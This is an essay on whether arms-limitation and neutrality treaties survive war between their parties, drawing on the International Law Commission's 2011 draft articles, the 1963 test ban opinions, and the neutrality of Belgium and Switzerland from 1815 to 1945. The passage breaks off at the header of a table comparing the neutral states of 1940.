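# Do treaties restricting dangerous technologies survive war between their parties?

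## What happens to a treaty when its parties go to war

Since the nineteenth century, states have made treaties to limit or ban weapons and activities they consider unusually dangerous, such as explosive bullets, poison gas, battleships, nuclear tests and landmines. Some people now propose similar agreements on developing artificial intelligence (AI). States often want such a treaty because they are potential enemies, and some of them may eventually go to war with each other. International law has rules on what then happens to the treaty, but they are newer and more disputed than one might expect. They also settle only part of the question, because a treaty can survive a war in some respects but not others.

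### Four meanings of survival

Legal survival means that the treaty still binds its parties during the war, whether or not they obey it. Compliance in war means that the parties do what the treaty requires while they are fighting. Most arms treaties also work through inspections, data exchanges, meetings and secretariats. This treaty machinery may run or stop regardless of whether the treaty is still legally binding. Resumption is the treaty's return to full operation after the war.

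A treaty can remain legally binding after its inspections stop and one party breaks its limits. Suppose two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, agree to keep no more than 200 long-range missiles each and to admit each other's inspectors twice a year. In the fifth year they go to war, and both expel the inspectors within hours. Neither government renounces the treaty, so the cap still binds both. Sudland stays at 200, but because its factory has run out of engines, not because of the treaty. Norland secretly builds 60 more. After the armistice, neither side lets the inspectors back.

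Suppose instead that Sudland lawfully suspends the treaty on the first day of the war, openly builds 60 missiles, then scraps them and readmits the inspectors after the armistice. The cap restrained nobody during the war, but this treaty ends up in much better condition than the one that stayed in force throughout. In either version, a historian could defend the claim that the treaty held or the claim that it did not.

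### What kind of rule, and what kind of exit

War also affects different kinds of rules differently. A limit on what states may build or hold in peacetime, such as a cap on missiles, is a bargain about preparing for war. Once war comes, whichever side expects the cap to put it at a disadvantage has a strong reason to drop it, and its enemy knows this. Rules on conduct in war, such as the ban on using poison gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, apply almost entirely during fighting, so a doctrine under which war ended them would make them pointless. A permanent status for a territory, such as the neutrality of Belgium before 1914, usually matters to states well beyond the ones at war. A single treaty can contain more than one of these kinds of rules. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, for example, forbids its parties to stockpile or use anti-personnel mines.

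A state can free itself from a treaty's obligations in two main ways. Suspension pauses the obligations, which should later resume. Withdrawal ends them permanently for that state, usually after a notice period. Termination ends the treaty for all parties.

States at war may also keep or drop a rule for reasons that have little to do with the treaty's legal status. One is reciprocity, which means keeping a rule because the enemy keeps it, and only for as long as the enemy does. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act done in response to an enemy's breach, to make the enemy stop. Reprisal and the collapse of reciprocity are easy to confuse because either can lead a state to answer a gas attack with gas. But a state carrying out a reprisal accepts that the ban still binds it and claims only a limited exception, while a state that regards the ban as purely reciprocal considers itself free of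 it for as long as it likes once the enemy has broken it.

Some older treaties included a version of this mutual dependence in a general participation clause, which makes the rules binding only if every belligerent in the war is a party to the treaty. Under Article 2 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, for example, one small non-party that joins either side can free all the great powers from the rules in their dealings with one another. The 1949 Geneva Conventions instead bind the parties among themselves even when a non-party is also fighting.

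### From "perishable things" to the 2011 articles

The old doctrine held that war, as the opposite of peace, broke off all relations between the belligerents and so ended all their treaties. The modern reference point is the *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011) by the International Law Commission, a body of jurists who codify and develop international law for the United Nations. The commentary quotes an English admiralty judge who in 1817 called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations disappear with the first hostility. Zrilič (2022), in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, finds state practice supporting this view well into the nineteenth century.

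The courts were never unanimous, though. In 1823, six years after the English ruling, the US Supreme Court held that when war breaks out, treaties meant to be permanent and to cover war as well as peace are "at most, suspended while it lasts". The Lieber Code, the Union army's instructions of 1863 for the American Civil War, also challenged the old doctrine. According to Zrilič, the opposite view, that war does not affect treaties, with some exceptions, had become popular by the early twentieth century.

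Lawyers then proposed two tests for telling the exceptions from the rest. In 1920 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo asked whether a treaty provision was inconsistent with the nation's policy or safety in wartime. His case, *Techt v. Hughes*, concerned a treaty with Austria-Hungary on land. In 1921 Cecil Hurst, a British international lawyer, proposed that a treaty's survival depends on what the parties intended when they made it, just as the duration of a private contract does. The two tests often give the same answer, but they might not for a cap on weapons. Two rivals may well have intended their missile cap to hold in a crisis and beyond, but a government at war can easily argue that the cap endangers the nation.

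In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929), the US Supreme Court gave a rough list of which treaty provisions survive war. It said that provisions on what states must do in war remain in force, as do boundary settlements and rights to hold land, but that war annuls treaties of alliance and friendship, which have a "political character". The Court did not mention arms limits, which were rare at the time. The distinction has since made it harder to argue that they survive war, because agreements between rivals about their armaments are highly political.

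None of this was settled law. In *First report on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, Brownlie (2005) cites Hurst's 1921 remark that practitioners found the textbooks less helpful on this question than on almost any other. He also notes that the leading English textbook still called the whole question unsettled in 1948. French writers kept the old doctrine as their starting point and added exceptions to it. Brownlie thought their reasoning was contradictory because, if war lies outside the law, it is hard to see why it should abolish some treaties and spare others.

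The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the general code on how treaties begin, operate and end, deliberately leaves open what happens to a treaty when its parties go to war. The International Law Commission, which prepared the text, reasoned in 1963 that studying the subject would require it to consider which wars are lawful under the UN Charter. In 1966 it added that hostilities between states are now an "entirely abnormal condition" whose consequences do not belong among the ordinary rules. The diplomatic conference at Vienna then inserted Article 73, under which the convention does not prejudge any question about a treaty that arises from an outbreak of hostilities between states.

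Article 73 does not stop the rest of the convention from applying in wartime. A belligerent can still argue that performance has become impossible, or that circumstances have changed fundamentally. But the conditions are strict, and Zrilič reports that courts have generally been wary of the argument from changed circumstances. In one exception, the European Court of Justice accepted the European Community's suspension of its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia after war broke out there in 1991, though the country's dissolution probably mattered as much as the fighting.

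### The Commission's test

The Commission returned to the subject in 2004, with Brownlie as its special rapporteur (the member who prepares the drafts), and adopted 18 articles in 2011. Under Article 3, the core rule, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, whether the treaty is between the belligerents or between a belligerent and a state at peace. The Commission modelled this rule on *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985), a resolution by the Institute of International Law, a learned society of international lawyers.

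Article 3 establishes only that war does not automatically end a treaty. Whether the treaty continues has to be examined in each case. Caflisch, who took over from Brownlie as rapporteur in 2009, reads it the same way in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*. Zrilič describes the articles as containing a presumption that most treaties survive, but the International Law Commission considered such a presumption and deliberately left it out, concerned that it would not reflect existing law.

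Articles 4 to 7 set out, in order, what to consult when deciding whether a treaty survives a war. Under Article 4, if the treaty contains provisions on its operation in armed conflict, those apply. If it has none, or they are inconclusive, Article 5 applies the ordinary rules of interpretation, under which the words are given their meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, with the drafting history as a supplement. Brownlie based his 2005 draft on the parties' intention, but the Commission removed the word, partly because drafters so rarely indicate what they want to happen in a war. The commentary adds that when drafters do have a view, putting it in the text is "a practice worth encouraging".

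If interpreting the treaty does not settle the matter, Article 6 calls for considering all relevant factors. These include the treaty's subject, purpose, content and number of parties, and the war's territorial extent, intensity and duration. In a civil war, they also include the degree of outside involvement. The commentary does not assign weights to these factors, but it supports limiting the effect on treaties with many parties outside the fighting.

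The Norland–Sudland treaty is vulnerable to suspension. It has no war clause, its preamble about "stable relations" could support either side, and its only two parties are fighting each other. Norland would have a respectable argument that the treaty can be suspended in a general war lasting years, but a poor one after a three-day border clash.

Article 7 supplies some help from outside the treaty, in the form of an annex of twelve treaty types whose subject matter implies that they continue, in whole or in part. They are treaties on:

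- the law of armed conflict
- permanent regimes, status and boundaries
- general rules of international law ("multilateral law-making treaties")
- international criminal justice
- friendship, commerce and private rights
- human rights
- the environment
- international watercourses
- aquifers
- the founding of international organisations
- the peaceful settlement of disputes
- diplomatic and consular relations

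A treaty's being on the list creates only a rebuttable presumption. A July draft of the International Law Commission's commentary (2011) called these presumptions "weak and rebuttable", but the final version dropped "weak".

### Giving notice, dividing the treaty, starting again

Even a state with good grounds to suspend, withdraw from or terminate a treaty must, under Article 9, notify the other parties or the treaty's depositary that it intends to do so. The notice takes effect when the other parties receive it. They may object within a reasonable time, and the dispute then goes to negotiation, arbitration or another peaceful method. The issue stays open until the parties settle it, which could easily take until the end of the war if they are fighting each other. The notice requirement still distinguishes a state that claims a right to suspend from one that simply violates the treaty. Norland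 built its missiles in secret and notified nobody, so it has broken the treaty and cannot claim to have suspended it. Under Article 12, a state can also lose its right to suspend if it expressly agrees that the treaty continues or behaves during the war as if it did.

Suspension or termination normally covers the whole treaty. Article 11 allows some clauses to be treated separately if they can operate on their own, they were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and continuing the rest of the treaty would not be unjust. Courts have treated parts of the Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States differently. The US Supreme Court ruled that the War of 1812 had ended the article letting each country's subjects enter the other's territory, while an English court held that the article on landholding was permanent. Arms treaties may be harder to divide. If Sudland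 stops the inspections but insists that the cap continues, Norland can reply that it accepted the cap only because it could check Sudland's compliance.

Article 13 provides two ways to restore a treaty after a war. The former enemies can agree to revive any treaty, including one that was terminated. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy, for instance, gave each Allied power six months to tell Italy which pre-war treaties it wished to revive. A treaty that a party only suspended needs no new agreement. Any party can call for it to resume, since the wartime reasons for the suspension have gone. The Institute of International Law had gone further in 1985, holding that a suspended treaty should resume operation as soon as possible.

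### The attacker and the attacked

Two further articles make the outcome depend on who started the war. Under Article 14, a state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with that defence. The state may not terminate the treaty on this ground, and the right does not override rules designed for war, such as the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 15, a state that commits aggression may not terminate, withdraw from or suspend a treaty because of the resulting war if doing so would benefit that state.

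This rule produces a lopsided result when applied to an arms limit. If Norland attacked Sudland, Sudland may suspend the missile cap for itself and build more missiles, but Norland must stay under the cap. Few governments that have already launched an illegal war will comply. The rule also depends chiefly on the UN Security Council to identify the aggressor, and until the Council decides, the situation remains, in the commentary's phrase, "in limbo". Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision, and all five have nuclear weapons, so the parties to the most important arms limits are among the states that Article 15 is least likely to be applied to.

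### Where an arms control treaty would fall

The annex has no category for arms control or disarmament. This omission does not settle whether such treaties survive war, since the International Law Commission describes the list as purely indicative. But a lawyer arguing that one does survive has to fit it into a category made for something else or rely on the open-ended factors in Article 6.

Bans on using a weapon most clearly survive war because they belong to the law of armed conflict. The commentary quotes the British jurist Arnold McNair as saying that treaties regulating warfare remain in force during war and need no revival afterwards. The category extends to agreements "relating to" the law of armed conflict. One could argue that a ban on stockpiling gas relates to the ban on using it, but a numerical cap on missiles has no such connection.

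The category of treaties that create a permanent regime or status plainly includes those that neutralise or demilitarise territory. McNair conceded that the treaties neutralising Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg were "certainly political", but held that war did not abrogate them, because their object was to create a permanent system. That reasoning might extend to a worldwide weapons ban of unlimited duration. However, nearly all the commentary's examples concern territory, and the Commission admits that the limits of the category are uncertain.

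A ban with many parties perhaps has its best chance of surviving war if it counts as a multilateral law-making treaty, one that lays down general rules for states' future conduct. The commentary relies heavily on two letters from January 1948, one from the US State Department and one from the British Foreign Office. Both letters concern non-political treaties, such as postal and air navigation conventions. Both departments accepted that war may suspend such a treaty between opposing belligerents, but denied that war ends it. The Foreign Office held that the treaty revives automatically with the peace. The State Department added that it stays in force throughout between belligerents and neutrals. So even if an arms ban qualifies as a law-making treaty, this practice is better evidence that the ban would resume after a war than that it would remain in force between enemies during one.

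Treaties that found international organisations are another category that war does not, as a rule, affect. This helps preserve the organisation behind an arms agreement with its own inspectorate, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It does not guarantee the inspectors access to a country under attack, because the commentary leaves it to each organisation's own rules whether activities pause during a conflict.

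The two-party cap fits none of these, and it conflicts directly with the right of self-defence under Article 14. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said it did not believe that environmental treaties could have been meant to deprive a state of that right. A government at war would surely cite this reasoning against a limit on its weapons. But environmental treaties affect military action only incidentally, whereas states that sign an arms limit know they are giving up means of defence and may have accepted that loss. Still, under the Commission's scheme, the peacetime cap between two belligerents has the weakest claim to legal survival of any agreement considered here.

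### The 1963 opinion on the test ban

In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article I of the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion" in those places. Read literally, those words would cover a bomb dropped on an enemy, so government lawyers had to consider whether the treaty barred the United States from using nuclear weapons in war.

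The General Counsel of the US Defense Department concluded that one must presume the test ban does not prohibit the use of nuclear weapons in war, because the treaty does not expressly say that it applies to them in wartime. The State Department's Legal Adviser agreed. The General Counsel observed that treaties outlawing weapons or actions in war normally state expressly that they apply in war, to avoid the rule that war may suspend or annul treaties between the belligerents. The opinion lists examples from the 1868 declaration on explosive projectiles to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Brownlie reproduces the reasoning at length.

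The Soviet government read the treaty the same way. Richard (2016), in *Legality of Nuclear Demonstration Shots in Wartime*, recounts that when American diplomats raised the point with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, he "looked baffled" and replied that the treaty dealt with tests. Schwelb (1964), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*, drew on the two American opinions to interpret "any other nuclear explosion". He noted that the Italian jurist Giorgio Gaja had also found that the treaty does not regulate the use of weapons in war.

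The conclusion that the ban never covered wartime use is well supported, but it concerns only the ban's scope. Whether war suspends the ban is a separate question, which matters if a belligerent resumes *testing* in the atmosphere during the war to perfect a new warhead. The opinion hints at an answer by invoking the old rule, but did not need to decide. In the discussion that followed Richard's article, the international lawyer Marco Roscini saw good arguments both ways and leaned towards suspension. Erik Koppe went further and, citing Article 6 and the annex, thought it unlikely that the test ban "or any other arms control or disarmament treaty" would remain in force in an armed conflict. That is too sweeping, because the list is only indicative and many disarmament treaties have clauses of their own, but it shows how specialists may read the annex's silence.

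The General Counsel's 1963 reasoning is also in tension with the International Law Commission's Article 3. The General Counsel treated the treaty's silence about war as a reason to think it did not apply in wartime, whereas the Commission treats silence only as the start of the inquiry. The Commission's July 2011 draft still quoted the opinion in its commentary on the law of armed conflict, but the final commentary leaves it out.

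### How much authority the articles have

The articles are not a treaty and are not binding in themselves. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2011 and commended them to governments. It considered them again in 2014, and in December 2017 it emphasised their value as guidance but postponed any decision on their final form. According to Zrilič, government representatives agreed in 2017 that it was too early to turn the articles into a convention, and he saw little political will to do so.

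The articles could still bind states where they reflect custom, the unwritten law that grows from consistent state practice. Zrilič accepts that some parts may do so but regards many others as heavily contested. Article 3 has the strongest claim to be custom. The Institute adopted its forerunner by 33 votes to one, with nine abstentions, and a member called it established law during the debates. The annex has a weaker claim. The International Law Commission acknowledges that relevant practice is unusually difficult to identify and that states are unlikely to supply much more, and the Commission had almost none to cite for some of the annex's categories. Governments have also disputed the definition of armed conflict, with Russia and Iran among those objecting to the inclusion of civil wars. An international tribunal first applied the articles only in 2020, in a Turkish construction company's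 claim against Syria, and Zrilič thinks the tribunal misunderstood the doctrine.

### The clauses treaties use for war

Given the state of the general law, a treaty's own text matters a great deal, because Article 4 puts it first. Drafters have used a handful of approaches. The most common is to say nothing about war, so the inquiry just described determines whether the treaty survives. The test ban, for example, has no provision on its operation in war.

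A wartime suspension clause, such as the one in the 1922 Washington Treaty on battleships, lets a party stop complying while it is at war. The treaty may then not bind that party during the war, but it is more likely to resume afterward, because the party can suspend its obligations lawfully and the treaty defines when they apply again. The interwar statute on international waterways has a milder clause, which keeps the statute in force in wartime as far as the rights and duties of belligerents and neutrals permit.

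The opposite device is the wartime withdrawal bar, which delays a party's withdrawal until the war it is fighting has ended. The 1949 Geneva Conventions and the Mine Ban Convention both contain one. Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Convention takes six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months run out must wait for the conflict to end. A bar on withdrawal does not expressly rule out suspension, which became important when Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention.

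Most nuclear agreements have a supreme-interests clause, which allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its highest interests. The 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty both require three months' notice. Neither clause mentions war, but war is the clearest example of an extraordinary event, and the withdrawing state judges for itself whether its interests are in danger. The other parties can also cite the clause to argue against suspension, since the drafters foresaw an emergency and provided for withdrawal with notice.

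Finally, some treaties, including the conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, forbid an activity "under any circumstances" or in nearly the same words. The phrase leaves no obvious room for a wartime exception. It applies to developing and stockpiling the weapons and, in the chemical and landmine conventions, to using them. This wording comes closest to solving the problem that peacetime limits face under the Commission's scheme.

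But the phrase binds only parties, so its strength depends on how a party may leave. The Mine Ban Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both use it, but the first keeps a withdrawal from taking effect while the withdrawing party is at war, and the second lets a party leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not produce a nerve agent even when it is losing a war, but the convention stops prohibiting it from doing so 90 days after it gives notice.

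## The neutrality of Belgium and Switzerland, 1815–1945

The nineteenth-century treaties that made Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg permanently neutral don't say what happens to them in a war. They hardly needed to, because they restrict the movement of armies through a territory, which matters mainly when states are fighting. Even Erle Richards, an Oxford professor of international law who still held to the old doctrine that war ends treaties, made an exception for neutralisation in his introduction to the treaty collection of Oakes and Mowat (1918), because the outbreak of war brings such a treaty into operation. There was therefore never much doubt that these treaties legally survived war, but it was uncertain whether states would comply with them.

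Any state can stay out of a particular war, and the law of neutrality then protects its territory while the war lasts. A permanently neutral state commits itself to neutrality in advance. Littell explains in *The Neutralization of States* (1920) that it may fight only to defend itself, and even in peacetime it may not take on commitments that could draw it into someone else's war. Other states promise in return to keep their armies out. Some may also become guarantors and promise to defend the arrangement against anyone who breaks it.

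### What the powers promised

In March 1815 the powers at the Congress of Vienna declared that they would recognise Switzerland's neutrality. Napoleon had just returned from exile, and in May the same powers asked the Swiss to join the coalition against him and let its armies through. The Swiss agreed. According to King's Collections' *Swiss neutrality*, the coalition had delayed the start of Switzerland's neutrality partly so that its troops could enter. In Paris on 20 November, after Napoleon's defeat, the powers formally recognised Switzerland's perpetual neutrality and guaranteed its territory. They added that nobody should draw any unfavourable inference from the passage of their armies.

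The French text "recognises" Switzerland's neutrality but "guarantees" the integrity and inviolability of its territory (reproduced in Cavaleri, *Did the Final Act of the Congress of Vienna Define Switzerland's International Borders?*, 2023). In 1894 the Swiss historian Paul Schweizer concluded from this that the powers had never guaranteed the neutrality itself. Littell considers the distinction too fine, since the earlier declarations did guarantee the neutrality, and suspects Schweizer of wanting to free Switzerland from foreign supervision. That wish was reasonable, because a guarantor with a duty to defend a country's neutrality can also claim a right to say how the country should conduct it.

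Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. Article 7 of the 1839 settlement, reprinted in *Primary Documents*, made it "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" and obliged it to observe that neutrality towards all other states. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the settlement; the Netherlands signed it but did not guarantee it. Oakes and Mowat read the guarantee as a separate promise by each of the five powers. They also note that Belgium took on the heavy task of defending itself by force, although its own Congress had opposed neutrality. The treaty does not specify what a guarantor must do, how quickly, or who decides whether a breach has occurred.

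Luxembourg became neutral by treaty in 1867, after Napoleon III's attempt to buy it had brought France and Prussia close to war. The treaty required Prussia to withdraw its garrison and Luxembourg to demolish its fortress and keep only enough troops to maintain order. It also placed the neutrality under the "collective Guarantee" of all the signatories except Belgium. Within two months the British prime minister, Lord Derby, told Parliament that if the guarantors disagreed, none of them could be called on to defend Luxembourg alone. Since the most likely invaders, France and Prussia, were both guarantors, a disagreement was almost certain whenever Luxembourg needed help. Littell calls Derby's doctrine a fallacy and argues that a collective promise should be at least as strong as a simple one.

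Austria's annexation of Cracow in 1846 had already shown that guarantors might do little to protect a neutral state. The Congress of Vienna had also made Cracow a neutral republic, but Austria annexed it with the complicity of Russia and Prussia. Britain and France, which had signed the same settlement, only protested.

### Belgium in 1870

When France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, both declared that they would respect Belgian neutrality. Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, then published evidence that Napoleon III had recently discussed annexing Belgium. The British government under William Gladstone made treaties with Prussia on 9 August and France on 11 August to reinforce the 1839 guarantee.

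In the French treaty, published in The London Gazette as *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, Napoleon III agreed to respect Belgium's neutrality for as long as the German side did. If German armies violated it, Britain would use its army and navy to help France defend Belgium, but would take no part in the general operations of the war. The Prussian treaty had the same terms, with the roles of France and Prussia reversed. Both were to run until a year after the peace, after which Belgium's neutrality would again depend on the 1839 treaty alone.

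This arrangement was cleverer than the original guarantee. Each belligerent knew that entering Belgium first would bring it a new enemy, and that its opponent faced the same penalty, so neither had to trust the other's good intentions. Britain had also kept its commitment narrow enough to be believable.

The French and Prussian armies both stayed out of Belgium, even though the decisive battle, at Sedan, took place only about ten kilometres from its border. Belgium disarmed and interned the French soldiers who escaped across it. It is hard to tell how much the new treaties contributed to this restraint, which Littell calls "little short of miraculous", because Prussia had a direct route into France across their common frontier and was winning from the first weeks.

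Luxembourg came closer to losing its protection. Bismarck accused it of letting French troops and supplies use its railways and notified the other signatories that Prussia no longer considered itself bound to respect Luxembourg's neutrality. He dropped the matter in January 1871. By then, as Oakes and Mowat point out, Prussia's victories had made any action against Luxembourg unnecessary.

### Belgium in 1914

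After 1871 France built a line of fortresses along its new border with Germany, and in the 1890s it became Russia's ally. The German general staff decided that in a war on two fronts it would have to defeat France within weeks. It planned to send most of the army around the fortresses, through Belgium, and then turn east against Russia, and by the summer of 1914 it had no other plan ready.

In 1912 Joseph Joffre, the chief of the French general staff, also wanted permission to enter Belgium, without waiting for the Germans to do so first. His government refused because it feared losing British support. This is perhaps the best evidence that the guarantee restrained anyone before the war. It did not deter Germany, which expected to win before British troops could make much difference.

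On 31 July 1914 Britain asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France promised to, but the German foreign ministry would not commit itself. On 2 August German troops occupied Luxembourg, and that evening the German envoy in Brussels delivered a note demanding passage through Belgium. In the note, which *Primary Documents* gives in translation, Germany alleged that French forces were about to march through Belgium along the Meuse. It offered to guarantee Belgium's independence, leave after the war and pay for any damage, but said it would treat the Belgians as enemies if they resisted. They had twelve hours to answer. Belgium refused on the morning of 3 August, and the invasion began the next day.

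The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to the German parliament on 4 August that the invasion was "a breach of international law" and promised to make good the wrong once Germany had achieved its military aims. He defended the invasion as necessary, arguing that France could wait before attacking through Belgium but Germany could not. He did not suggest that the treaty had lapsed or that the war had suspended it, so Germany accepted that the treaty it had broken was still in force.

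Germany offered a second justification in October. After occupying Brussels, the Germans had found records of talks in 1906 between the Belgian chief of staff and the British military attaché about landing 100,000 British troops, and they published these as proof that Belgium had abandoned its neutrality. But the plan applied only if Germany attacked first. Oakes, a retired Foreign Office official, and Mowat, writing in wartime Britain, find no fault with Belgium, though they concede that it held no matching talks with Germany about a British or French attack. Littell points out that the Germans discovered the papers after the invasion, so the papers cannot have been a reason for it.

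Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador in Berlin, reported that on the evening of 4 August an agitated Bethmann Hollweg accused Britain of going to war with a kindred nation "just for a scrap of paper". This became the most famous remark about the treaty and was very useful to British propaganda. In January 1915 Bethmann Hollweg told an American journalist he had meant that the British themselves regarded the treaty as a scrap of paper, because they were really fighting for their own interests.

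### Did the guarantee bring Britain in?

British records partly support him. On 29 July the Cabinet concluded that defending Belgium was a question of policy more than of legal obligation, as Young recounts in *Emotions and the British Government's Decision for War in 1914*. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, relied mainly on the danger to Britain if Germany controlled the Belgian and French coasts when he spoke to the House of Commons on 3 August. He also quoted Gladstone, who had denied in 1870 that a guarantee binds every party to it regardless of circumstances.

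British ministers had meanwhile agreed that only a "substantial" violation of Belgian neutrality would compel them to act. A senior Belgian official had once advised that, if the Germans crossed only the Ardennes in the south-east, Belgium should protest, withdraw its troops north of the Meuse and stay quiet. If Germany had taken that route and Belgium had followed this advice, Britain might well have concluded that the guarantee did not require it to fight.

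But British interests had not been enough to persuade the Cabinet to go to war on 1 August 1914, and they were the same on 4 August, when Britain declared war. According to the Parliamentary Archives' *Cabinet Notes of David Lloyd George*, before the Belgian crisis there was no Cabinet majority for war even if Germany attacked France. On 31 July the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, wrote that "everybody longs to stand aside" (*Asquith's notes, 31 July 1914*, transcribed on the blog From the Heart of Europe). After Germany invaded Belgium, only two ministers resigned, according to The Conversation.

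History News Network's *Hard Truths about Britain's Entry into World War I* is more sceptical. It argues that a small group around Asquith, Grey and Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, manoeuvred their reluctant colleagues into war by presenting them with decisions already taken. They mobilised the army late on 2 August, before any German soldier had entered Belgium. This is good evidence that the leading ministers wanted to intervene anyway, but it does not explain how they persuaded the others. Probably they wanted war because of their view of British interests, and the invasion of Belgium allowed them to enter it at once with an almost united government. Without the guarantee, Britain might have joined weeks later under different ministers, perhaps too late to help stop the Germans short of Paris in September.

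The occupation of Luxembourg two days earlier had no such effect. Grey told the French that Britain would follow Derby's reading of the collective guarantee, which gave Britain a respectable reason not to act. Italy and the Netherlands, which had also guaranteed Luxembourg, stayed neutral throughout that August, and nobody went to war over Luxembourg. The wording of the two treaties may explain the difference, but Luxembourg also has no coast, and British troops could hardly have reached it. In both cases Britain's legal position and its interests favoured the same course, so comparing the cases cannot show which mattered more.

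### What guarantors could enforce

By August 1914 Belgium's five guarantors could not act together. Prussia, now the core of the German Empire, was the invader, and Austria was its ally. France and Russia were already at war with Germany or about to be, so Germany lost little by offending them. Only Britain could still threaten to abandon neutrality and fight Germany, but it did not issue a clear ultimatum until the invasion was under way, whereas in 1870 it had put its commitment in writing before either army came near Belgium.

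An earlier warning might not have stopped Germany. Its general staff had long assumed that a British force would arrive and considered it too small to matter. The National Archives in London suggests that Bethmann Hollweg probably underestimated Britain's commitment to Belgium. A clear British statement in late July could have helped him argue against the generals, but he would still have had no other plan to offer them.

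The guarantee did bring Belgium allies and eventually restored its independence, but only after four years in which Germany occupied all but a western corner of the country, where it released chlorine gas in 1915. The peace treaty of 1919 ended the neutral status of Belgium and Luxembourg. Article 31 states that the Belgian treaties of 1839 "no longer conform to the requirements of the situation". The 1839 settlement therefore remained legally in force through the war, and the victors discarded it afterwards because it had failed to protect Belgium.

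### Switzerland in the First World War

While its troops were invading Belgium, Germany congratulated Switzerland on its determination to defend its neutrality. Switzerland had mobilised about 220,000 men in the first days of August, from a population of under four million. Belgium had nearly twice as many people, but it had introduced general conscription only in 1913, and its army was small and poorly equipped.

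The Swiss army was thus a more serious obstacle, and there was less to gain by defeating it. A German army advancing through northern Switzerland would have had to cross the Jura mountains and would then have faced the French fortress of Belfort, still far from Paris. The French nevertheless worried about such an advance, and in the winter of 1915–16 their staff prepared a plan to counter it.

Two senior Swiss staff officers put their country's neutrality at risk by passing the army's intelligence bulletins to the German and Austrian attachés, which became known in early 1916. Switzerland also depended on imported coal and food, and each side would supply it only if it could control where the goods and the products made from them ended up, so the Swiss accepted foreign supervision of much of their trade. Aircraft strayed over the border and a few dropped bombs, but no belligerent army tried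 to march through.

### Switzerland in the Second World War

The danger was greater in 1940. After France's defeat in June, Germany, Italy and the territories they controlled almost completely surrounded Switzerland. Within days of the armistice, German staff officers began drafting an invasion plan. They revised it several times, and by the autumn it was called Operation Tannenbaum. Hitler never ordered the attack, and historians still disagree about why.

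Many Swiss long credited their army with deterring a German invasion. In the summer of 1940 its commander, General Henri Guisan, decided to withdraw most of his forces into fortified positions in the Alps, giving up the main cities if necessary. From there the army could destroy the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels before the Germans reached them. An invasion would have taken a lot of time and resources and been partly pointless. But the Alpine fortifications were far from ready that summer, and in July the government sent home about two-thirds of its troops. The army was therefore a weaker deterrent in the months when German planning was most active than it was later.

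Germany was meanwhile getting much of what it wanted from Switzerland without fighting. Trains carried German coal through the Alpine tunnels to Italy, which could no longer import it by sea. Swiss firms supplied arms and machine tools, and the Swiss government financed many of the purchases with credits that eventually exceeded a billion francs. The Swiss National Bank bought about 1.2 billion francs of gold from the German central bank, which had looted some of it from Belgium and the Netherlands. In return Germany received Swiss francs, which other neutral countries still accepted and which an invasion would have made useless.

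The Allies also had reasons to leave Switzerland alone. They sold it gold for francs and gathered intelligence there. Switzerland looked after British interests in Germany and German interests in Britain, including the welfare of prisoners of war. But Germany had far more influence over what the Swiss did because of geography.

Swiss pilots shot down 11 German aircraft in May and June 1940. After Germany threatened retaliation, Switzerland released the German airmen it had interned and ordered its fighters to stop engaging intruders. In November, under German pressure, it began blacking out its towns at night because British bombers were using the lights to find their way to Italy. Foreign aircraft violated Swiss airspace more than 6,000 times during the war. In the worst incident, on 1 April 1944, American bombers hit the town of Schaffhausen by mistake and killed 40 people.

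Compliance in war was therefore uneven. The belligerents respected the central ban on marching armies through Switzerland but routinely violated its airspace. Switzerland itself complied less well with the rules on trade than with those on troops. Under the 1907 Hague rules, a neutral state may let private companies sell arms to belligerents, but government credit for one side's arms purchases is hard to reconcile with neutrality.

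Germany had a pretext for invading Switzerland. In June 1940 its troops captured French files showing that Guisan had secretly arranged for French help against a German attack. The arrangement resembled the Anglo-Belgian talks of 1906 and arguably went further. In 1914 Germany had used records of those talks to defend its invasion of Belgium after the fact, but it kept the French files in reserve and never acted on them.

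Switzerland's neutral status is still in place, and the legal scholar Benjamin Meret treats the country as a permanently neutral state in the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Neutrality in Situations of Belligerent Occupation* (2026). The powers imposed neutrality on Belgium, and the historian Olivier Meuwly maintains in Swissinfo that stronger countries imposed it on Switzerland too, to isolate France. Belgium, though reluctant at first, fought for its neutrality in 1914. Both points count against the argument that Swiss neutrality lasted because neutrality suited the Swiss, who had professed it for centuries, better than it suited the Belgians.

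### The neutral states of 1940

The guarantees cannot explain why Switzerland escaped invasion. Its neutrality, recognized in 1815, had largely the same guarantors as Belgium's, and none of them could have rescued it in the summer of 1940. The remaining explanations are the military value of the route through the country, the likely losses from invading it, and the benefit to the belligerents of leaving it alone. Germany's treatment of other European neutrals in 1940 provides a rough test of these explanations.

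| State | What its territory offered Germany | International promises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
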